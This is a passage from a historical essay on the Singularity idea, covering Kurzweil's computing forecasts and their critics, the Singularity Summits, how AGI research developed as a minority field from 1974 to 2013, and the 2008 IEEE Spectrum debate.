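dV/dt = k e^(gt) V.

The growth rate now rises exponentially as well, a pattern Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The formula at the end of his derivation grows more slowly than this because it has t² in the exponent, but the curve he fits to the 49 machines is a true double exponential. Even double exponential growth never reaches infinity on any date, unlike von Foerster's population curve or Moravec's equation. Kurzweil himself says that growth rates will remain finite after the Singularity, and that history will only appear to break, to minds like those of people today.

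Kurzweil extended the law from computers to technological progress in general, whose pace he thought was doubling every decade. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of progress at the present rate, but he expected that much progress within 25 calendar years. Doubling the pace every ten years would give 30 years, but Kurzweil arrived at 25 because he thought the doubling itself was speeding up. By the same reasoning, he expected about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century.

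This extension is much weaker than the chart because a "year of progress" has no agreed unit, whereas anyone can check the price and speed of a computer. The result also depends on which inventions the forecaster chooses to count.

### From computer prices to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated that a human brain can perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. By 2005 he was using the rounder 10¹⁶. He conceded that the estimate could be badly wrong but didn't think it mattered much, since if the price of computing halves every year, ten years make up for a thousandfold error.

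Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010 and $1,000 to buy the same computing power by 2020. He expected scientists to have working models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s. He predicted that combining the hardware and the models would produce human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, and he bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

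In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses a second calculation to date the Singularity. He compares the computing capacity the world produces in a year with the capacity of all human brains, which he puts at 10²⁶ calculations per second (ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each).

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing in a year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
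| Capacity produced in that year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil expects computers to match the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, but he says this won't be a Singularity because it won't yet profoundly expand intelligence. He chose 2045 because he expects machine intelligence to exceed that of all humans a billionfold by then.

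The multiplication is right, but the top row requires very steep growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace Kurzweil reported for 2005, that would take until the early 2060s. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, the doubling time has to shrink to about six months. Kurzweil also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, which counts specialised chips and spare computers borrowed over the internet. From there, yearly doubling would take until the early 2050s. The 2045 date therefore depends on double exponential growth rather than ordinary exponential growth.

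The AI Impacts page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) finds other gaps in the book's argument. The calculation counts only the computers made in one year instead of all the computers in use, though this probably changes little. A more serious gap is the choice of a billion. If machines equal to the whole of humanity appear every year from the early 2030s, it's hard to see why the profound disruption should wait another decade or more. A billion makes sense as a safe upper limit by which something drastic should surely have happened, but that is not the same as predicting when it will happen.

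The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, repeats his forecasts that AI will surpass the human level by the end of the 2020s and that the Singularity will occur by 2045.

### The step from hardware to intelligence

Kurzweil's critics mostly attacked the step from computing power to intelligence. A computer with a brain's raw capacity is no more intelligent than any other computer until somebody writes the right software, and Kurzweil accepted this. In both the essay and the book he called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and the software even more important. He said the hardware forecast had been controversial in 1999, but informed observers had since mostly accepted it and the dispute had moved to algorithms.

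Kurzweil's answer was to copy the brain's methods. He argued that scanners were roughly doubling their resolution every year and that researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. He described a simulation of the cerebellum, built at the University of Texas, with more than ten thousand neurons and three hundred thousand synapses. The researchers gave it a classic conditioning task, in which a subject learns to blink at a tone previously paired with a puff of air. After they tuned it, the simulation learned and unlearned the response much as people and animals do. When they removed parts of it, it failed in the same way as rabbits with similar brain damage. He also argued that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complex, because the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word.

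The cerebellum example partly supports Kurzweil. The researchers got realistic behaviour without copying every cell, but the region has very uniform wiring and they modelled one of the simplest forms of learning. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil had confused collecting data with understanding it. Data might grow exponentially while insight grew at a steady pace, as in genetics, where sequencing became vastly cheaper but the understanding of genes advanced slowly. AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil shows brain science is moving fast in some sense, but never compares its speed with that of hardware or says how many years the remaining work will take. His date of "by the end of the 2020s" is therefore based on a forecast about hardware, and he hasn't shown that neuroscience will be ready by then.

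AI has since advanced through language models, which learn from huge quantities of text rather than from brain scans. Kurzweil briefly considered something like this in the 2001 essay, where he predicted that computers would learn to read by the century's second decade and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. He wrote only a few sentences about this but pages about brain scanning, which he called the most compelling way to get the software.

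### How reviewers received the book

*The Singularity Is Near* came out in September 2005 and got plenty of attention. Later printings include a page or two of praise from newspapers and an endorsement from Bill Gates, who called Kurzweil the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI. Joy contributed a call for further dialogue. The selected praise includes Janet Maslin of the New York Times finding the book "startling in scope and bravado" but omits her view that much of its thinking was pie in the sky.

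Readers who already knew the subject found little new in the book. Reason (2005), in *Reading "The Singularity is Near"*, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that it could have been called "The Modern Futurist Consensus: a Review". He still thought it very useful because it presented ideas from a few small communities to a popular audience. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, liked the book but thought that Kurzweil had covered the dangers of engineered viruses and nanotechnology thoroughly and neglected those of AI.

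The economist John Quiggin was sceptical of the book. On the blog Crooked Timber, John Q (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, summed up the general response as a polite version of a fellow blogger's verdict, "bollocks". A week later, Quiggin (2005) posted a proper review, *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*. His copy had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. He saw this as part of a pattern in which computing and communications had advanced quickly while progress in most other technology had slowed sharply. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, he wrote, and nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the Pill.

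Quiggin thought the appeal to Moore's law was the only part of Kurzweil's case worth taking seriously, and he worked out how Moore's law might affect an economy. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much of it, total spending on computing rises by half. If this continues year after year, computing makes up more and more of the economy, and growth accelerates towards the pace of Moore's law. If people buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter, and if this continues, computing becomes almost free and almost irrelevant to growth. Steady growth of about 3% a year continues only if demand stays balanced between these two cases, which economists call a knife-edge.

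Quiggin guessed that demand was slightly on the explosive side but thought the process could stall. Many problems may be like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power. He concluded that the Singularity was "still best considered as science fiction". Yet he didn't rule out an extraordinary burst of growth, and thought even a small probability of one was worth planning for. He noted that most critics didn't go that far.

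### The Summits and Singularity University

The Singularity Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, which brought it closer to wealthy people. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, backed a fundraising drive that matched donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the Institute's board of advisers.

On 13 May 2006 the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day event at Stanford. Kurzweil was the main attraction, but the organisers also invited doubters, among them Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The San Francisco Chronicle previewed the day under the headline "Smarter than thou?" Summits followed in San Francisco in 2007, San Jose in 2008 and New York in October 2009. At these events Yudkowsky, whose following was mostly online, appeared on the same programme as a bestselling author and well-known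 academics.

In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, opened Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. It ran courses meant to prepare future leaders for accelerating change, but awarded no degrees. AI was one subject among several, including biotechnology and energy. In 2012 the university bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute, which soon afterwards dropped "Singularity" from its name.

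### How the meaning shifted

Vinge had made greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and the Institute's founders built their mission on self-improving AI. By 2005, general readers were getting a different definition. The Wall Street Journal's reviewer of Kurzweil's book, who quotes the review in Hot Air's *Is The Singularity Here?* (2026), defined the Singularity as the point when technological progress has transformed society so much that today's predictions are likely to be far off. That definition doesn't mention machine intelligence. Quiggin began with accelerating change in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology, and presented AI as one cause of the transformation. Kelly's endorsement describes more change in the next five minutes than in the past million years.

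These few definitions don't establish how everyone used the word, but they come from the book's most prominent readers, and they agree. They also follow Kurzweil fairly closely. He included Good's mechanism, writing in 2005 that machines would redesign themselves in ever-faster cycles, but he treated it as one part of a much larger acceleration and calculated his date from the price of computers. A chart with a date on it was probably also easier to pass on than an argument about machines designing machines.

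Critics of accelerating change could now seem to have refuted the intelligence explosion too, and vice versa. Quiggin's examples of slow cars and slow post are good evidence against the claim that technology as a whole is accelerating, but not against Good's argument, which required rapid progress only in machine design. In his 2007 essay on the three schools, Yudkowsky tried to separate the meanings again.

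### "The rapture for nerds"

The Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod jokingly called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the belief of some evangelical Christians that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The phrase caught on, often as "the rapture of the nerds". Alex Beam of the Boston Globe likened Kurzweil's vision to a mix of the Rapture and Buck Rogers. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan quoted MacLeod's phrase in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, and argued that the Singularity is a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He said that a yearning for transcendence was understandable, but that engineers should be working on poverty, climate change and disease instead of indulging in escapist fantasies.

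Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison systematically in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, under the name "apocalyptic AI". He argued that popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil share a structure with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In his account, believers feel out of place in a world divided between good and bad. In the modern version, the good side is minds and machines, and the bad side is weak, mortal bodies. Believers expect a new world to replace this one soon, and people to enter it in purified bodies, which in the modern version means as uploaded minds or robots. Geraci traced where the ideas came from and what they did for the people who held them, and didn't set out to test the forecasts.

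Kurzweil replied that he had reached his view through data. He had started studying technology trends to time his inventions, not to find a substitute for religion. He thought his critics wrongly pictured progress as linear. Other proponents added that a forecast can resemble a religious story and still be true, so a critic has to show what is wrong with the argument itself. That is a fair reply to Horgan's label, but it doesn't address Geraci's claim about cultural origins.

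However, Kurzweil weakened his own reply in *The Singularity Is Near*, which promises the defeat of ageing and perhaps of death, ends with intelligence spreading through the universe until it "wakes up", and describes evolution as moving towards the qualities that people attribute to God. The comparison fits the Singularity Institute less well. Yudkowsky had insisted from the start that the event would be secular, and he soon stopped expecting it to turn out well by itself. In the Rapture, God saves the faithful, whereas Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence could be a disaster for everyone unless somebody first solved a hard technical problem.

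## How general intelligence became a minority pursuit in AI research, 1974 to 2013

While Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were writing about minds far beyond the human level, most AI researchers were working on separate tasks such as speech recognition, scheduling and computer vision. But the proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which launched AI as a discipline, rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Müller and Bostrom quote this conjecture in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and write that in the early 2010s general AI was merely a long-term guiding idea, which only a "small minority" wanted to pursue directly.

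### Early promises and the AI winters

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Simon and Allen Newell had built a program called the General Problem Solver, which they intended to handle any problem that a user could state as a starting position, a goal and a set of permitted steps. It looked for steps that reduced the difference between the current position and the goal.

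The number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with the length of the solution. With ten permitted steps at each point, a five-step solution is one of 100,000 possible sequences, and a twenty-step solution is one of 10²⁰. Rules of thumb for skipping unpromising steps helped with puzzles, but they did not help enough with problems like those in everyday life.

Researchers also struggled to give computers everyday knowledge. American Heritage, a history magazine, recounts that in the 1970s nobody could get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. Researchers kept reaching dead ends, so they narrowed their goals to single problems such as vision. Some of this narrowing was a response to failure and would probably have happened even with generous funding. Brooks (2018), a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, describes one such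 retreat as "a bowing to the technological realities of the day" and thinks human-level intelligence still attracted most researchers to the field.

Funders then pushed in the same direction. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He divided the field into the automation of specific jobs, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of work on general-purpose robots. He thought the first two had a future, but he judged the bridge, the part closest to general intelligence, a failure, largely because the number of combinations programs had to consider grew too quickly. Britain then cut AI research at all but a few universities.

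Wikipedia's article *AI winter* traces the phrase to a public debate at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body in the United States. The article describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders then make severe cuts, and serious research ends. A later version dates the two main winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.

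The second AI winter began with the commercial failure of expert systems, programs that applied hand-written if–then rules to one specialised job, such as diagnosing infections. Companies bought them in the early 1980s, often with special computers to run them on, and the market for those computers collapsed in 1987. A year later the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military programme, stopped new spending on AI. The failure was little evidence against general intelligence, because expert systems were among the narrowest of programs. But it made researchers wary of promising too much, and those who wanted to build a whole mind had promised the most. In the 1990s many researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" in grant applications and wrote "machine learning" or "informatics" instead.

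### Grants and benchmarks

American funders had been moving towards concrete results since 1969, when Congress told the Defense Department to pay only for research directly related to a military function. DARPA, the department's research agency, had previously funded AI laboratories with few conditions, but in the 1970s it increasingly wanted work the armed forces could use.

Day-to-day research changed more in the mid-1980s, when DARPA started a new round of work on speech recognition. Its programme manager, Charles Wayne, insisted on a common test. Every team developed its system on the same recordings, and a neutral government laboratory then scored the systems on recordings that no team had heard. The usual score was the word error rate:

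error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

A speech recognition system that gets 8 words wrong, misses 3 and adds 1 in a 100-word passage has an error rate of 12%. If a rival gets 11% the next year, everyone can see the improvement. The funder can defend the expense, and a reviewer can accept the paper without judging a theory of the mind. Researchers in text search, handwriting and image recognition adopted similar tests, called benchmarks.

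This worked very well for individual tasks, but it was bad for generality. Suppose one program scores 60% on each of ten tests, while ten specialist programs score 80% on one test each. Only the general program can do all ten, but it scores lower than a specialist on every test, so a student with three years of funding left would be unwise to build it.

### Complaints from the field's founders

Some of the field's founders disliked the result. Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory with John McCarthy in 1959, told an audience at Boston University in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". Minsky had spent much of his career on commonsense reasoning, the ability to grasp everyday assumptions, and he thought researchers had given up on it. He was especially critical of work on small robots, complaining that graduate students were wasting three years soldering and repairing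 them "instead of making them smart", according to Wired News' *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003). Other pioneers defended the field by pointing to advances in law and medicine (Baard, 2003). Those advances were real, but they don't address Minsky's complaint that researchers had settled for that kind of success.

Davies (2005), a younger researcher, partly agreed with Minsky in *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped*. Davies called him a hero and admitted to growing dissatisfied with much AI work for the same reason. The only great current project on common sense that Davies could name was Cyc, a long-running effort to write common sense down by hand.

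In his 1998 lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that slow progress and "the demand to exploit what has been discovered" had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that excluded human-level intelligence. He thought that taking these definitions seriously held back students in particular.

Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had worked on Shakey, an early robot that planned its own actions, said that a concern for "respectability" had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He heard colleagues say that people used to criticise AI as flashy and that, having made solid progress, the field shouldn't risk its reputation. As a result, he said, they concentrated on aids to human thought and neglected machines that could think for themselves. Bostrom quotes the passage in a 2014 book, and Santilli reproduces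 it online. Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit* compares human-level AI to an unclimbed peak, and part of the field's history to detours on the way up.

In 2005, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in his AAAI magazine article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". To pass, programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could then measure progress toward generality by the fraction of jobs that programs had mastered, as Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* explains. Nilsson required only that a program be able to do a job, whether or not anyone actually automates it, because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, suggests making the test more exact with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for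 them.

A big enough collection of specialist programs could pass the employment test, but Nilsson argued for a general-purpose system with a limited set of built-in abilities, which people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists his test among many proposals and says there is still no generally accepted one.

These critics had a stake in the matter. Minsky and McCarthy had each spent decades on symbolic reasoning, in which programmers write knowledge down explicitly, and by 2000 many younger researchers had left it for statistics. Some of what they saw as lost ambition may have been the decline of their own methods. But their reputations were secure, and the pressures Nilsson and McCarthy describe would affect anyone trying to build a career. Their accounts are therefore more credible than those of people who were raising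 money for a rival approach.

### Where the term "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Hardly anyone else adopted the term, which Gubrud used to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation.

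Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had turned to building AI, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin about systems with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned about Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

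Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for nearly the same thing, but Goertzel and Pennachin saw two problems with that term. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built systems like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" was close to the familiar "AI", and it recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel admitted that "AGI" had weak points too, since no real system is totally general and nobody has an entirely clear idea of what intelligence is.

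Goertzel's blog post dates the book to 2005, while IBM gives the usual date of 2007. The difference hardly matters, but much of the early history of AGI comes from Goertzel's memory, and he had a stake in how people told it.

### The AGI conferences and their designs

Goertzel acknowledged that stake in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, saying that a main goal had been to make it easier to attract money or volunteers to his own projects. In 2005 he began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in human immortality, after persuading him that AGI could solve the biology of ageing. Klein tried for a while to raise money from investors, then decided that this would be easier once AGI had a higher profile.

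In 2006 the two men organised a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and covered the expenses themselves. Goertzel says he fully realised there that many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests" but kept quiet because they could damage their reputations. The first full conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and it has been annual since.

The community also started the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel's colleague Pei Wang ran it and preferred quality to quantity, and Muehlhauser said in 2013 that it had been pretty quiet for most of its history. It wasn't yet in the Science Citation Index, and many universities give academics credit only for papers in indexed journals. So a young researcher who published there might get no credit for it toward promotion, even if no colleague ridiculed the work.

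Goertzel wanted the conferences to stay neutral about methods, and the designs that people brought to them had very little in common:

- **AIXI**, by Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical ideal. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to shorter ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it.
- **OpenCog**, Goertzel's own project, has several learning and reasoning algorithms that share one network of knowledge.
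- **NARS**, by Wang, is a reasoning system built on the assumption that it will never have enough knowledge or time.
- **Soar**, the background of Paul Rosenbloom, a regular participant, applies if–then rules to a short-term memory and turns solved problems into new rules.
- **LIDA**, by Stan Franklin at Memphis, makes small processes compete for attention and broadcasts the winner's information to the rest.
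- **The Gödel machine**, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own program whenever it could prove that the change was worthwhile.

Selmer Bringsjord, another regular, worked with formal logic in McCarthy's tradition. Much of the other work was theoretical. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring wrote the first two papers in the 2011 proceedings (listed in dblp's *AGI 2011*), about what very intelligent agents would do if they could modify their own code or deceive their own senses. Progress on such questions can't be measured by small drops in an error rate.

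### DeepMind

In 2010 Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a game designer and a neuroscientist. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he says that they wanted to be the first company to build AGI and that at the time "nobody was talking about AI". Researchers submitted hundreds of papers to AAAI's conference the next year, so this is false if taken literally, but it may be a fair description of investors. Peter Thiel, already a backer of the Singularity Institute, became an early investor after Hassabis and Legg spoke at the institute's 2010 Summit.

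Hassabis also says in the interview that a very ambitious project needs intermediate goals, so that people can see they are heading in the right direction. DeepMind used games for this. In December 2013 it reported a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen, using the same network design and settings for each. The program beat a human expert at three of them. Game scores were as easy to compare as word error rates, and using one learning method for seven games tested generality a little. Google bought the company the following month for about $500 million.

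### How small the AGI community was

Two conferences in August 2011 offer a useful comparison. AGI-11 ran from the 3rd to the 6th in Mountain View, California, and AAAI's annual conference ran from the 7th to the 11th in San Francisco, about an hour's drive away. The table also includes NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference, and figures for 2012. The AGI figures come from the 2011 and 2012 volumes of *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thorisson and Looks 2011; Bach, Goertzel and Iklé 2012). The AAAI figure comes from ConfIDent's *AAAI 2011* (2023), and the NIPS figures come from Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*.

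| Conference | Papers submitted | Size relative to that year's AGI conference |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-11 | 103 | 1 |
| AAAI-11 | 975 | 9.5 times |
| NIPS 2011 | 1,400 | 13.6 times |
| AGI-12 | 80 | 1 |
| NIPS 2012 | 1,397 | 17.5 times |

The ratio is similar for attendance. Müller and Bostrom count 111 people at Oxford in December 2012, of whom 104 attended AGI-12 and seven came only for a sister meeting on the risks of AGI. NeurIPS had 1,676 attendees that year, about 16 times as many as AGI-12 (NeurIPS, 2025).

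In 2011 AGI-11 received about 4% of the papers submitted to the three conferences together. Its share of all AI research was smaller, because vision, language and robotics had large conferences of their own. According to AGI-11's *Accepted Papers* (2011), it accepted 27% of submissions as full papers. AAAI's rate was similar, at 25%, but this doesn't show that the submissions were equally good.

These numbers include only people who labeled their work "AGI", so they understate how many cared about the goal. AAAI (2011) lists a special track on "integrated intelligence" at its conference, and researchers who built models of the whole mind could also go to small conferences on cognitive systems. But according to AAAI's announcement, the keynote went to David Ferrucci of IBM, who had led the team that built Watson to win one television quiz show.

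A count of papers can't be used to distinguish researchers who avoided general intelligence out of fear for their reputations from the many who had concluded that the direct approach wasn't working. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s risked being thought "a nutcase". He was speaking from memory, and he looks better if the mainstream was hostile and turned out to be wrong. Nilsson was a senior figure in that mainstream, so his complaint about respectability gives Goertzel's account some support.

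### Funders who did pay for breadth

Funding is harder to measure, because figures exist only for individual projects and nobody seems to have calculated a total for AGI. The projects do show that not all large funders were hostile.

In 2002 DARPA put Ronald Brachman in charge of the office that paid for much of its AI work. He started a group of "cognitive systems" programmes to build machines that could reason, learn from experience and explain themselves. The largest project, CALO, was meant to be an office assistant that learned from its user. The research institute SRI International led it from 2003 to 2008, with several hundred people and roughly $150 million. The voice assistant Siri began as a spin-off of CALO. Under another programme, BICA, teams designed architectures for a whole mind based on psychology and neuroscience, but DARPA ended it after the design phase.

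Brachman was also president of AAAI, and in his 2005 address he urged researchers to put the separate parts of AI back together. The association had held a symposium in 2004 on achieving human-level intelligence through integrated systems. Its magazine also published a paper on AGI by Goertzel and co-authors from IBM and elsewhere. A symposium and an article are small commitments, but they suggest that the association did not consider the subject disreputable.

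Google hosted AGI-11 at its headquarters. IIIM's *Summary of Workshop on Self-Programming, 2011 (AGI-11, Google, CA.)* (2011) describes a day of talks there on programs that write their own programs. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was an invited speaker. Google's involvement lent the conference respectability, but there is no sign that the company funded the designs presented there. The organisers advertised the AGI conference series as the only major one devoted wholly to creating general intelligence at the human level and beyond.

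Private investors and the press sometimes took an interest too. In March 2005 the *New York Times* and other papers reported that Numenta, a new company founded by PalmPilot inventor Jeff Hawkins, would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI. Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry* opens with this announcement and argues that the quest for human-level AI is futile.

The largest sum came at the end of the period, in January 2013, when the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project for funding of up to about €1 billion over ten years. The European Union eventually contributed around €400 million. The project's director, Henry Markram, hoped to simulate an entire human brain, but the project was mainly for neuroscience and medicine.

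CALO alone had a far larger budget than Goertzel and Klein could raise. Governments would fund work on broad AI if it came with a product or a scientific instrument, such as an office assistant or a brain model. Far less money went to people who openly proposed to build a general mind.

### Was narrow work the right route?

Nobody knew how to build a general mind, so it was reasonable for the field to solve separate problems, measure progress on each, and wait for methods that worked on many of them. Language models seem to support this approach, because they grew almost entirely out of work on specific tasks.

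Engineers working on speech recognition needed a way to choose between phrases that sound alike, such as "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach", so they built programs that estimated which word was likely to come next. Translation systems used these programs too. In 2012 a neural network won a well-known image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and companies began spending heavily on neural networks. In 2017 researchers at Google designed a new kind of network, the transformer, and tested it mainly on standard translation benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT models are transformers trained to predict the next word, as the speech engineers' programs did, but on far more text. OpenCog, NARS and Soar made no obvious contribution to this work.

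Money can't have been the only thing the AGI designs lacked. Cyc had decades of funding and CALO had a large budget, and neither became a general intelligence. Still, the AGI designs may not have had a fair trial, since they never had the money or computing power that neural networks later received, and neural networks also looked unimpressive until they had plenty of both.

A bigger weakness of the defence is that solving tasks one at a time usually didn't lead to generality. Chess programs, for example, became superhuman at chess without gaining other abilities. Predicting text is unusual because almost any knowledge can help with it. To continue the sentence "The capital of Mongolia is", a program needs some geography. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. If that's right, researchers who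 had spent thirty years working on word error rates were unintentionally close to a general method.

Few people in either camp expected this. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level machines. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, while 40% chose neural networks and 36% chose large datasets.

One part of the AGI community had a good theoretical reason to care about predicting text. Hutter's AIXI rests on Solomonoff's work on prediction, and in 2006 Hutter began offering prize money for compressing a sample of Wikipedia into the smallest possible file. Better prediction allows better compression, because a word to which a program gives probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to store. A word with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. A program with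 more knowledge of the world predicts better and so produces a smaller file. But the rules counted the program's own size and limited its running time on an ordinary computer, which ruled out anything like the enormous networks that later succeeded.

The people who turned text prediction into general-purpose systems also didn't think of their work as narrow. OpenAI, like DeepMind, had declared that its goal was AGI. The methods came from researchers who competed on benchmarks, but much of the determination to scale them up came from people who wanted to build a general machine. The history therefore gives more support to the narrow researchers' methods than to the field's slight embarrassment about pursuing AGI.

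In slides from March 2004, McCarthy still preferred logic, which he called the most awkward approach "except for all the others that have been tried". He wrote that if logic succeeded, people would understand how to represent the information available for achieving goals, but that a system that learned or evolved "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding".

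## How scholars and AI researchers received the Singularity, 2008 to 2013

Researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence held an annual meeting of about a hundred people. Other AI researchers could spend a career on speech or vision without ever giving an opinion on the Singularity. Between 2008 and 2013, an engineers' magazine, the AAAI, a journal of consciousness studies and an academic publisher all took up the subject and got very different answers, partly because they asked different people and partly because "the Singularity" meant Kurzweil's forecast to some of them and Good's intelligence explosion to others.

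### The *IEEE Spectrum* issue

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of an international association of electrical engineers, published the special report on the Singularity in which Horgan complained of escapist fantasies. Its editor, Glenn Zorpette, wrote the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*. He explained why a mere journalist should doubt Kurzweil's view that some people now alive will live indefinitely: "Because we all know it's wrong." That isn't an argument, but he also gave a fair reason for suspicion, which was that the forecasters kept predicting immortality would arrive just in time for them to benefit. Most of the contributors he invited had not taken a public side, and they disagreed considerably with one another.

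Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, denied that technology was accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers get cheaper and the Pill change how people lived.

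He also gave an example of how extrapolation goes wrong. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. If the trend continued, people would transmit thoughts at the speed of speech by 2020, and some time later the computer would transmit their thoughts before they had them. The extrapolation does not account for how hard people must concentrate to send each bit. Like Quiggin's complaint about slow cars, this weakens the case for accelerating change but hardly affects Good's argument.

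The economist Robin Hanson looked at a long stretch of history in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* and thought another great jump in growth was quite possible. He measured growth by population in the earliest era and by world output in the latest.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
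| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | three weeks to three months | 60 to 250 times |

(The last row is 15 years divided by 250 and by 60. Hanson's article gives "a week to a month", which doesn't follow from his own figures.)

Hanson thought that only a replacement for human labour could have such an effect, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. His best guess was that engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a copy of it on a computer. The first such machine might cost many billions of dollars to build, but its first copy might cost only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. An economy could then make skilled workers as fast as it makes computers, and it would grow enormously even if no machine ever became cleverer than a person. Hanson's singularity therefore doesn't require an intelligence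 explosion, but it does require a pattern drawn from two transitions to hold for a third. Hanson admitted that it would be foolish to be confident of this, though he thought the pattern should not be ignored.

Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, expected machines to improve gradually, so he thought the singularity would be a period rather than an event, and would probably not come before 2030. He wanted to see a machine with the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, which he thought might take ten years or a hundred.

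*Spectrum* also asked ten well-known scientists and technologists for their opinions. Only three expected a singularity within 70 years, according to the blog Biology in Science Fiction. Hofstadter doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. The psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that people had also pictured domed cities and jet-pack commuting, and said that processing power was "not a pixie dust". Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil had extended, was also sceptical, but said he didn't know why.

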